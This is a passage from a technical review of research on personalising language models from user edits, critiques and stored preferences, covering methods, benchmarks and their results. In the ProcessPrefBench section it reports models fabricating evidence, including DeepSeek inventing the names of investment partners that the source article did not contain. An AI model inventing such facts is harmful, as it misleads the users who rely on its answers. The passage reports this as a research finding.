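| A preference | To favour the edited text over the draft | −log sigmoid(β log[p(x′)/p₀(x′)] − β log[p(x)/p₀(x)]) |
| A cost | To write drafts that need few changes | The predicted edit distance, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model |

Here p is the probability the model now gives a text, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. β controls how closely training holds the model to its original behaviour. In the example, the cost is two words.

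Imitating the edited text works well if people turn drafts into something close to ideal. Write γ for the smallest chance that the user turns a draft straight into the ideal text. Under their assumptions about how people edit, Misra and colleagues proved that

distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

The distance is 0 if two sources produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. Suppose the drafts are 0.8 from the ideal. If γ is 0.9, the edited texts are at most 0.08 away. If γ is 0.1, they may still be 0.72 away, and a model that imitates them perfectly will get no closer, however many edits it is trained on.

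Treating the edit as a preference avoids this limit, but the guarantee holds only if the odds that a user changes text A into text B, rather than B into A, reflect how much better B is. The pairs must also cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write.

Learning preferences from how much people change each draft needs the fewest edits when a simple formula can predict the amount of change and the original drafts are sometimes close to ideal. Misra and colleagues didn't test this method, because it is hard to implement.

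Their system for choosing between trained models during use picks, for each new text, the one with the lowest value of

average edit distance so far − α√(log t / n)

where t counts all the texts so far, n counts those written by that model, and α determines how much the system experiments. The second term favours models that the system has rarely tried, so one bad start doesn't rule a model out.

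Across the four combinations of task and editor, this system was at most 0.159 changes per word behind the best method. Imitation alone was up to 0.58 behind, and preferences alone up to 0.87. But a single model trained on both targets and preferences was at most 0.161 behind, so choosing during use barely improved the worst case. The result was similar when a different language model simulated the user.

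Fine-tuning leaves the user with nothing to read or correct. It also requires training a separate model for each person, which Gao and colleagues considered too expensive. They worried that further training could invalidate the safety tests developers run before releasing a model.

### Simulated editors and real ones

Apart from a few small checks, language models played the users in all these experiments. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested whether people give the same results. The task was to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for a particular audience. The researchers compared three systems, all running on GPT-4o: one that didn't learn, one that had the last five drafts and edits in its prompt, and one that kept a running list of inferred preferences.

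With simulated users, both learning systems produced better drafts after a single edit but then stopped improving, although each user edited 19 more summaries. Nearly everything that could be learned from GPT-4o's edits could apparently be learned from one example.

For the human version, the researchers recruited 76 people, and 64 finished. They excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who didn't change the first summary. The remaining 30 each worked through ten summaries, for either a children's television programme or busy managers.

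Putting past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement over the ten summaries. The drafts improved for the people whose system kept a list, but there were only eight such people, and all of them seemed to have simply cut sentences. That system was also slower, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

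The groups were small, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. The systems were also simpler than CIPHER and didn't look for similar past cases. The evidence about how people edit is more convincing. Summaries for children averaged 87.6 tokens when people edited them and 157.3 when GPT-4o did. The difference was much smaller in summaries for managers.

One of the preferences GPT-4o inferred was that "the user shortened the summary significantly". This was true, but the next summaries were no shorter. The sentence describes a change to one draft without giving the length of either version. "Shorter" is relative to a particular draft, so a system that stores the feedback without the draft loses the point of comparison. A rule such as "about 90 tokens" would have recorded a length, although nobody has tested whether it would have worked.

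Another of their examples shows how a list of preferences can misrepresent someone. A participant writing for children's television received a dry summary of a Google research tool and cut it to two sentences that were nearly as dry. From this one edit, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences, including a "factual tone" and a "lack of imagery". The draft had contained no imagery to remove, and the instructions had asked for something exciting and fun. But GPT-4o had been prompted to draw conclusions from what the user had left alone as well as what they had changed.

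The amount of editing was also a poor guide to what people thought of a draft. Before editing each draft, participants rated how well it suited its audience. The correlation between these ratings and edit distance was only −0.32, where −1 would mean that edit distance tracked their opinion perfectly. People might leave a draft unedited because it is excellent or because they are tired.

### What people leave unchanged

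People often stay close to whatever starting point they see, a tendency called *anchoring*. Someone who edits a draft may therefore keep sentences they would never have written. They may keep a sentence because they like it, because they can put up with it or because they didn't notice it, and the edited text looks the same in all three cases.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to produce texts where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each person wrote some of the texts alone. For the rest, they supplied the details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. The researchers then measured how similar the texts were in style, using a program designed to recognise authors.

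Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, not just towards human writing in general. People replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help", switched to British spelling or added religious language. But the edited texts were much closer in style to the language model's writing than to what the same people wrote alone. Each person's edited texts were also more similar to other people's edited texts than to that person's unassisted writing.

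The participants didn't seem to notice this difference. They judged their edited texts to be as representative of their style as the ones they wrote alone. For this kind of writing, 58 of the 81 would prefer to edit a draft in future, while 20 would rather write without AI.

Baumler and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may overlook traces of the language model's style, or the program may detect features that don't matter to them. The second would be good for systems that learn from edits, because people would be changing everything they care about. If the first is right, such a system will treat its own style as the user's preference and keep reproducing it.

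The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. People did different writing tasks with and without a draft, so some of the measured gap may come from differences between the tasks. They also invented the details and never sent the texts, so they might have edited a real apology more thoroughly.

Anchoring also affects the analysis by Misra and colleagues. If people rarely turn a draft into what they would ideally have written, γ is small, and imitating their edits will leave a large gap. Learning from texts that people write alone, as PROSE does, avoids anchoring. But asking for new samples would make the assistant much less convenient, so this approach works best for people who have already written something similar.

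### Descriptions, samples and numbers

Even a detailed description of someone's style doesn't replace samples of their writing. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to fill in a profile of 28 aspects of style, from hedging to paragraph length, based on four samples of a person's past writing. Most entries include supporting quotations and habits to avoid. The system writes a draft from the samples, then revises it twice using the profile.

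The researchers measured how much the generated text overlapped with what the person had written. The system beat the standard method, which simply puts the samples in the prompt, in 25 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 10.2%. Writing from the profile without the samples gave worse results in all 27. A method that needs much less computation, which prompts the model to work out the style silently before writing, came close to the full system.

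The profiles captured some specific habits, such as a music reviewer's sign-off. But people don't always follow their own habits. One researcher's profile included advice to avoid the first person, because the four sample abstracts were impersonal, but the researcher used "we propose" in their next abstract. A quotation proves that someone once wrote a certain way, but it doesn't show that they want to do so again.

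A system could instead store a preference as a *steering vector*, a list of numbers representing the difference between a language model's average internal activity when it writes with some trait, such as a formal tone, and when it writes without it. Adding the vector to this activity while the model is writing pushes the text towards the trait. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 such vectors for the preferences in PLUME, using two small language models. Formal tone and bullet points worked well, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least successful. Many vectors had less effect on emails and summaries than on the short questions used to create them. Combining several vectors weakened each trait and made the text less coherent, which is a serious drawback because most people have several preferences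 at once.

*From Weights to Words* combines numbers with language. In this method, which lets people correct what a system infers from their choices, a language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs of films or moral dilemmas. It groups these reasons into ten named qualities, such as "emotional depth". The method then finds a direction for each quality among the 4,096 numbers that represent an option. Each person therefore needs only ten weights, and every weight has a name. The method chooses the weights w that minimise

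−Σ log sigmoid(w · Δφ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

Δφ is the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected option, and w̄ contains the weights implied by the statements the person has confirmed or corrected. The first term favors weights that explain the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards w̄. λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms.

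About 450 people took part in each of two experiments, one on dilemmas and one on films. Each made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw what the system had inferred about three of the qualities. One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the accuracy of predicting other choices by the same person:

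| | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named qualities in place of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Letting people confirm or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Letting people change statements on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named qualities helped more than the corrections. Corrections were most useful after only a few choices, when the system had little other information. The choices were between complete options, and nobody has tried the method on edits, where the two versions may share most of their text.

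For films, confirming and removing statements didn't improve the predictions. They scored 0.7 points lower, a drop that could easily be chance. But people clearly preferred the summary of their taste made with their corrections to the one made without them.

What people do with a description in later work may be better evidence than whether they approve of it. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that stores fragments of a user's past prompts and suggests them again in similar situations. It records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or rewrites each fragment. If the user keeps rewriting the same preference, it saves the new wording and suggests that first. If they often remove a fragment in a particular situation, it suggests that fragment less often there. But these records can't distinguish a user who accepts a fragment without reading it from one who agrees with it, so anchoring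 can affect descriptions as well as drafts.

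## How widely a critique should be applied

A system that has stored the description "prefers short texts" still has to determine which texts the description covers. Suppose someone reads the summary at the top of a report and says "shorter". They may mean that summary, all summaries of reports, or everything the system writes for them, and the word "shorter" doesn't indicate which.

If the system applies the critique too narrowly, next week's summary will be too long again and the person will have to repeat themselves. This is annoying but easy to fix, because they can see the problem. If the system applies it too widely, it may also shorten a letter to a job applicant and drop the line about what to bring to the interview. The person may not notice, because nothing on the page shows that a line is missing.

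Because the two mistakes have different costs, the system should apply the critique to a new task only if

P(in scope) > cost of misuse / (cost of misuse + cost of a missed use)

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the person meant only this summary, a 40% chance that they meant all summaries and a 20% chance that they meant everything (the numbers are invented). The critique then has a 60% chance of applying to the next summary and a 20% chance of applying to the letter. If wrongly shortening a summary is as bad as wrongly leaving it long, the system should shorten it when the chance is above 50%, so it should shorten the next one. If a wrong cut in a letter is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold rises to 75% and the system should leave the letter alone.

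### What the wording reveals about scope

A person's choice of words can hint at how widely to apply their critique. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour and its texture, each between −2 and 2. The guide can see the three mushrooms in a tourist's first patch but not those in later patches, and can give only one piece of advice.

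An *instruction* names a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one, and the tourist picks at random if that mushroom isn't there. A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2", which helps in any patch with a blue mushroom. In feedback on a report, "cut the second paragraph" is an instruction, and "I only read the conclusions" is a description.

Which kind is better depends on the speaker's *horizon* H, the number of situations the words have to serve, counting the present one. The average value of the advice is

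U(words) = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

Here U_present is the expected value in the patch the guide can see, and U_future is the expected value in an unknown patch. Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points now and 0 later, while a description is worth 1 point in either case. With a horizon of 1, the instruction is worth 2 and the description is worth 1. With a horizon of 2, both are worth 1, and with a horizon of 4, the instruction is worth only 0.5.

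A listener can reason backwards from the words to the guide's values w, using the pragmatic inference that interpreted "make it pop". The listener usually doesn't know the horizon, so the calculation considers every possible one:

P(w | words, patch) ∝ Σ_H P(words | w, patch, H) × P(H) × P(w)

For each horizon, the listener estimates how likely a guide with these values would be to choose these words, then weights that estimate by the horizon's probability. This *joint inference* also updates the listener's beliefs about the horizon. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of the present patch, so it should influence later choices less.

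The same reasoning works for "shorter". In this invented example, the person either likes all texts short or finds only this paragraph too long.

| | Likes all texts short | Finds only this paragraph too long |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of "shorter" with a short horizon | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of "shorter" with a long horizon | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Belief if the system assumes a short horizon | 0.50 | 0.50 |
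| Belief if the system assumes a long horizon | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Belief if both horizons seem equally likely | 0.61 | 0.39 |

People who are thinking about later texts, and don't want them all short, would usually say "this paragraph is too long" rather than just "shorter", because they would expect the system to keep shortening things. A system that assumes people are thinking that far ahead therefore treats an unqualified "shorter" as evidence that they want later texts to be short too. If the person was only thinking about the paragraph, the system generalises too far.

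Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated this mistake with guides who cared only about the patch in view. A listener who assumed the guides were also thinking about later patches did worse in those patches than one who took the words literally. A listener who jointly inferred the rewards and how far ahead the guides were thinking drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the problem.

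For *How to talk so AI will learn*, 99 people played the guide and chose their advice from menus. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit zero, one or three unknown patches after the first. Nearly all of them used both kinds of advice, and they favoured instructions only when there were no later patches. The researchers measured how well different listeners would do in new patches, where always picking the best mushroom would score 1.75. A listener who took the advice literally scored 0.79, and one who assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon assumed. A listener using joint inference scored 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 of one who knew the true horizon, apparently because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

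Even a fixed assumption about the horizon beat literal listening here, because many of these guides were thinking ahead. But the horizon only represents how many later patches a guide has in mind, and the model draws all of them from the same nine kinds of mushroom. Someone who says "shorter" about a summary may want the next ten summaries to be short too, but not their letters. To represent this, a system would have to infer which situations the person had in mind as well as how many.

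### Training a model to stay within the scope

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, made an early attempt to teach language models where a critique stops applying. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which came from GPT-4. One example is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." Their method, C3PO, turns each piece of feedback into training data:

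1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the feedback might apply and writes examples. If the feedback asks for code without explanations in answers to specific Python questions, "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is *in scope*.
2. GPT-4 also writes *near-scope* requests, which look similar but shouldn't be affected, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for processing language. Unrelated requests, such as when the Haitian revolution began, come from an existing collection.
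3. The model that is to learn from the feedback answers all the requests. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

Training minimises

L_preference(in scope) + λ₁ L_target(unrelated) + λ₂ L_target(near scope)

The first term trains the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The other two train it to imitate its original answers, so that it behaves as before where the feedback doesn't apply. Misra and colleagues tried the same two kinds of training on edits. λ₁ and λ₂ determine how strongly the training preserves the model's old behaviour.

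Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral 7B, a small open model. In the table, a higher score is better in the first column and a lower one in the second.

| Method | Gain in following the feedback, in scope | Change in behaviour, out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
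| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training without the other two terms | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed many answers where the feedback didn't apply. C3PO worked somewhat less well where the feedback applied, but avoided most of the unwanted changes. The researchers also trained the model separately on two pieces of feedback and added the resulting changes to the model together. In ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as models trained on each alone.

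These results concern feedback with an explicit scope, such as "when drafting emails to my boss", which GPT-4 could turn into examples. "Shorter" has no explicit scope, and if GPT-4 had wrongly included letters, C3PO would have trained the model to shorten them.

### Carrying a way of working into another task

*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) uses remarks from real conversations. Over three months, two knowledge workers talked to an AI assistant in Margin, a product for reading and annotating web pages. Each picked out remarks that set a standard for future work, leaving out factual corrections and requests that applied only to the current task. They then matched each remark with another of their own tasks where they hadn't repeated the standard but following it should have improved the answer. This produced 66 cases.

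In one case, a product manager was reading about the prices of AI models, and the assistant proposed an analysis of market shares. The user replied that what mattered was who used the models and how. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a hiring platform for AI agents. The scoring distinguishes three kinds of answer:

- **0:** The preference is absent or contradicted, as in a plain list of the platform's features.
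- **1:** The preference makes a cosmetic difference. The answer mentions "enterprises" and "developers" but doesn't explain what they do with the platform.
- **2:** The preference makes a functional difference. The answer follows a user through a particular piece of work and uses this to explain the platform's design.

A separate check looked for severe failures, including fabricated evidence, meaning specific claims about such things as papers, people or data that the materials for the task didn't support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring. Yang and Liu tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen-Max and GPT-4o under five conditions, twice per case, which gave 1,980 answers. These are the averages for the three models:

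| What the model received besides the task | Preference score (0–2) | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 15% |
| The earlier conversation | 0.84 | 16% |
| Its own summary of the preference, to apply always | 0.87 | 19% |
| The same summary, to apply only when relevant | 0.77 | 17% |
| Memories selected by mem0, a memory system | 0.71 | 20% |

In paired comparisons against having no memory, the earlier conversation raised the score by 0.204 points (95% interval 0.143 to 0.269) and the always-apply summary raised it by 0.244 (0.177 to 0.313). These gains roughly equal raising one answer in four or five by one level. The difference between the two kinds of memory could easily be due to chance.

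Fabricated evidence became more common at the same time. It appeared in 5.8% of answers without memory, 10.1% with the earlier conversation and 10.4% with the always-apply summary. In one example, an investment analyst had complained that the assistant told her how to look up a name instead of giving it to her. Later she asked which partner at a firm had led each of about 15 investments. The article didn't include this information, but DeepSeek, with the earlier conversation in its prompt, applied her complaint and named a partner for every company. When it answered the same question again, it named different partners for several of them.

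A summary can also record the wrong preference, and no choice of scope will correct that mistake. All three models summarised the product manager's conversation as a preference for reliable data, which had come up in the same exchange, and left out who used the models and how. DeepSeek then followed its summary and rated how credible the data were.

The study has several limitations. One of the two users is also an author, and one user supplied 52 of the 66 cases. The researchers chose the relevant conversation for each task, so the models never had to find it among hundreds of others. The scoring is also uncertain. In a check of 30 answers, chosen to include many in which Claude had flagged failures, one person found four severe failures and another found three, while Claude had found 12.

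Some of the apparent rise in fabricated evidence may be harmless, although the analyst's list of partners clearly wasn't. Claude couldn't see the earlier conversation when it checked the answers, so it would have flagged true details from that conversation as well as invented ones.

### Always, or only when relevant

ProcessPrefBench seems to favour telling a model to apply a remembered preference every time, because the average score fell from 0.87 to 0.77 when models could decide for themselves. C3PO's small test model also followed in-scope feedback much less often when it first reasoned about whether the feedback applied. Models can be too reluctant to generalise. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested models on preferences that users had never stated but that followed from the same reasons as their stated preferences. The models did worse on these than on the stated ones, though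 a reminder in the prompt helped.

The opposing evidence comes from tasks where applying a preference can do harm. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had models write formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers for users with stored preferences. Some preferences suited the message, such as bold formatting, and others didn't, such as jokes or a nickname. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The researchers then added an instruction to use only appropriate preferences.

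| Model | Unsuitable preferences used: before → after | Suitable preferences used: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% → 12.8% | 88.7% → 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% → 40.7% | 87.6% → 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% → 14.0% | 87.9% → 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 21.5% | 87.3% → 86.6% |

The instruction reduced misuse of preferences far more than it reduced proper use. If applying an unsuitable preference is as bad as failing to apply a suitable one, leaving the instruction out would be better only if suitable preferences outnumbered unsuitable ones by more than 7 to 1 for DeepSeek, and by about 25 to 1 for GPT-5.2.

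The two studies disagree partly because of the cases they contain. In ProcessPrefBench the preference should always apply, so holding back can only lower a model's score. In BenchPreS about two thirds of the preferences are unsuitable, and it excludes borderline cases. Neither study measures how often a preference is suitable in a person's ordinary work, which a system would need to know to choose between the two policies.

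*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by testing each preference in two situations, one where it should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. Their wristband has plenty of credit in the first version and only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply from a list of four in both versions. But when it wrote its own answer to the second, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

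The eight models in the study, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra, were already instructed to use memories only when relevant. They still used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs, and handled both situations properly in only 4% to 18%. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%. These figures leave out answers that offered one option for each situation. Such answers may be sensible when the scope is unclear, so the test may slightly understate how useful the models' replies would be.

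Part of the difficulty is that a preference can be relevant to a question and still not be one to apply. A preference about coffee is relevant to any question about coffee, including one from a person who can't afford what they like. When Lu and colleagues used a filter to judge relevance, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. Systems like CIPHER, which retrieve preferences from similar past tasks, may have the same weakness, since tasks that look alike can call for different treatment.

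A preference can also be relevant to an answer without determining it. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, label whether a preference should be ignored, support the answer, or dominate it. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm probably doesn't want it when asking for something to fall asleep to. People ignored 86% of the preferences that had no bearing on a request, while the four models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier, ignored between 6% and 38%.

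### Deciding before writing

Models may be better at judging where a preference applies than their answers suggest. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) asked four open models to label each preference in BenchPreS as "apply" or "suppress". Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress, but still used them when it wrote the messages, scoring 9.44 on a scale where 10 is the worst.

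The researchers then asked the models to label the preferences first and write the answer afterwards. Telling the models that they would write an answer next made them more likely to choose "apply", even before they had written any of it. Telling them instead that they would only have to write "Task completed" had almost no such effect. The models could still distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before, but they needed less evidence to apply one.

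Making the decision in a separate request reduces this bias. The system first asks the model only to label which preferences apply, then puts the labels in the prompt for the answer. On BenchPreS, this lowered the four models' misuse scores from 9.0–9.5 to 1.1–3.3. Use of suitable preferences stayed about the same for Gemma and improved for the other three. This suggests that a choice between "always" and "only when relevant" works poorly if the model has to judge relevance while it writes.

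The gain was much smaller when the models had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations, with misuse falling only from 6.2–7.3 to 4.9–6.2. Critiques of drafts are more like these conversations than like a list of preferences, so the gain from critiques is probably closer to this smaller one.

A system can also settle the scope earlier, when it receives the critique. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns corrections to AI coding agents into rules. For each correction, the software decides whether the request should outlast the current task, whether it covers one project or all of them, and what exceptions it has. It can then check the agent's work against the rules that apply.

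The researchers tested the idea on 19 coding tasks drawn from one person's past corrections. Six models satisfied 55.0% of the applicable preferences when the prompt contained all the rules, and 54.0% when it contained only the relevant ones. Adding an explicit scope and a check to the rules raised the figure to 70.1%, but the researchers added both at once, so the scope may have contributed little to the improvement. In a larger test with simulated users, however, selecting the relevant rules reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

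When TellOnce can't work out the scope of a correction, it doesn't activate the rule. A bare "shorter" might therefore change only one summary, and the person would have to repeat it next time. The system could avoid this by asking, "Just this one, or all your summaries?"

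## Training language models on critiques and the revisions that follow

If someone says they want all their summaries to be shorter, a system can store that preference as text and add it to later prompts, or it can train the language model to write shorter summaries without a reminder. But training requires examples of good answers or scores for answers, and a critique such as "shorter" is neither.

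Most methods therefore begin with *critique-conditioned generation*, which means producing a new draft with the earlier draft and the critique of it as input. If c is the request, x the draft and f the critique, the model draws its revision x′ from

p(x′ | c, x, f)

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by when the verbal feedback takes effect. A critique in the prompt, such as a chatbot user's request for a change, improves one piece of work but has no lasting effect on its own. A critique used in training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and so affects its answers to people who never made the complaint.

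### Imitating the revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced a simple way to train on critiques, which they later named *imitation learning from language feedback*:

1. A language model writes a draft, and a person writes a critique of it.
2. A model writes several revisions, with the request, the draft and the critique as input.
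3. A program picks the revision that seems to make the best use of the critique.
4. Training makes this revision more probable as a first answer to the request, by minimising −log p(x′ | c).

The researchers first checked whether models could carry out the second step. They gave models sentences containing up to ten offensive words, with instructions to remove up to three particular ones. When they repeated this test in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), the largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest managed 8.2% and the smallest 1.2%, so the researchers used only the largest models from then on. (All of them are long out of date.)

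In the first study, the researchers wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. They generated 20 revisions of each summary and kept the one closest in meaning to the critique. Evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on these revisions to ones by the posts' authors 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised drafts. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points.

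In the 2023 study, hired annotators described the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. Picking the revision closest in meaning to the critique no longer worked better than picking at random. The annotators' critiques were more varied, while the researchers' own had often described what the better summary should contain. Asking a language model whether each revision incorporated the critique worked better, and evaluators preferred its choice to a random one 56% of the time. But picking the longest revision, which ignores the critique, worked better still, and evaluators preferred that revision to a random one 65% of the time.

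The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which were much better than the Reddit authors'. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each system's summaries to the annotators'.

| Training | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the drafts) | 22.5% |
| Imitate the unrevised drafts | 27.3% |
| Imitate the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitate the chosen revisions | 31.3% |
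| The same, then pick the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Revisions beat the annotators' summaries by a margin small enough to be chance. The last row adds a *reward model*, a program trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer. It also beat every other row in the table when used to choose among 64 summaries from the untrained system, so most of the improvement came from comparisons rather than critiques. With only 100 critiques, training on revisions did no better than training on unrevised drafts, unlike in the first study.

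Scheurer and colleagues also tested how much the critique contributed to the revisions. When the model revised without seeing the critique, evaluators preferred the revision to the draft 59.4% of the time, and the revision fixed the critic's main complaint 30.8% of the time. These rates rose to 63.9% and 49.6% when the model saw the critique, and to 69.1% and 57.4% when a program also picked the best of five revisions. Even the selected revisions failed to fix the main complaint more than 40% of the time, and a model trained on them learns to imitate those failures too.

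Testing a revision before training on it can catch some problems. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) applied critiques to 37 generated websites and had an AI agent try 100 tasks on them before and after. The revised sites generally worked at least as well as the originals, but this doesn't show that they were what the critic wanted.

### Dropping the critique or keeping it

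In Scheurer and colleagues' method, the critique helps produce the revision but is left out of the final training step. If someone said a summary should be shorter, the model learns to give the shorter version whenever it receives a similar request. This is useful if the critique applies to all summaries, but if it applied only to that one, training has made it a default, and the training example doesn't record that anyone asked for the change.

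The other option is to keep the critique as input during training. The model then learns what to do when someone says "shorter", and its summaries needn't change when nobody says it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to produce answers given a piece of feedback, first on collected examples and then on the model's own answers. When the model is in use, the prompt includes the feedback the user hopes to give, such as "clear and concise".

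Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with critiques in view may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. Hiding the critiques during training doesn't prevent errors, because a wrong critique can still lead to a bad revision, which the model then imitates. Scheurer and colleagues' mathematical justification for their method assumes high-quality feedback, which allows them to treat all the revisions as equally good candidates before picking one.

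### Learning from ordinary conversations

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on collecting their 2023 data and evaluating the results, but chatbot users criticise answers for free. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.3% of the messages contained praise, but in 26.5% the user tried again and gave some feedback, and this share rose to 83% after the fifth turn. Both feedback figures are much higher than WildFeedback's figure of under 4%, probably because Jin and colleagues also counted users who merely refined or clarified their request.

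In their first method, *user-guided rewrites*, a model revises the answer using the user's next message. It also uses the user's past conversations to write a *persona*, a description of the user's preferences. Training then teaches the model to prefer the revision to the original. Misra and colleagues did the same with direct edits, but here every prompt includes the persona, so the model can learn that a revision is better for this kind of user without learning that it is better for everyone.

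Many requests receive no feedback, so the second method doesn't use any. The model writes 64 answers to a request. A reward model with access to the persona then scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

To test both methods, the researchers held out the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 summarised each user's earlier conversations, then judged whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often o3 chose the new answer when the models had a persona in their prompts.

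| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Fits the person | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the draft or the feedback | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Training on rewrites made without the users' feedback gave about two thirds of the overall gain from training on rewrites guided by it. The feedback accounted for the rest, and it mattered most for tailoring answers to the individual user. Ten people also judged 50 answers each and preferred the two new methods to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Like o3, though, they were judging on behalf of strangers.

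The study may understate the value of critiques. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers replaced them with Llama's but kept the users' messages. Some users were therefore complaining about faults that the new answers may not have had.

Other results are less favourable to critiques. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without the user's feedback. When a large model did the revising, the answers revised without feedback were better. The paper reports that Liu and colleagues found the same in 2025, using a reward model as the judge. A judge that scores general quality may not reward a change that only one user wanted.

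Jin and colleagues also tried their method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed to a wrong step but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. A critique can apparently help even when it only shows where an answer went wrong.

### Scoring each word with the reply in view

Few users point to the exact words they object to, and a rewrite may change many words that were fine. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no rewrite. It is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to do without help (here, the user's reply) what it can already do with it.

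The method goes back to the model's original answer and calculates the probability of each token twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, its prompt also includes the user's reply, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. If xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, its score is

Aᵢ = log [p(xᵢ | c, f, earlier tokens) / p(xᵢ | c, earlier tokens)]

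A positive score means that the token looks better in the light of the reply, and a negative score means that it looks worse.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Next token | Probability before the complaint | Probability with the complaint in view | Score |
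|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| "," | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "water" | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| "is" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

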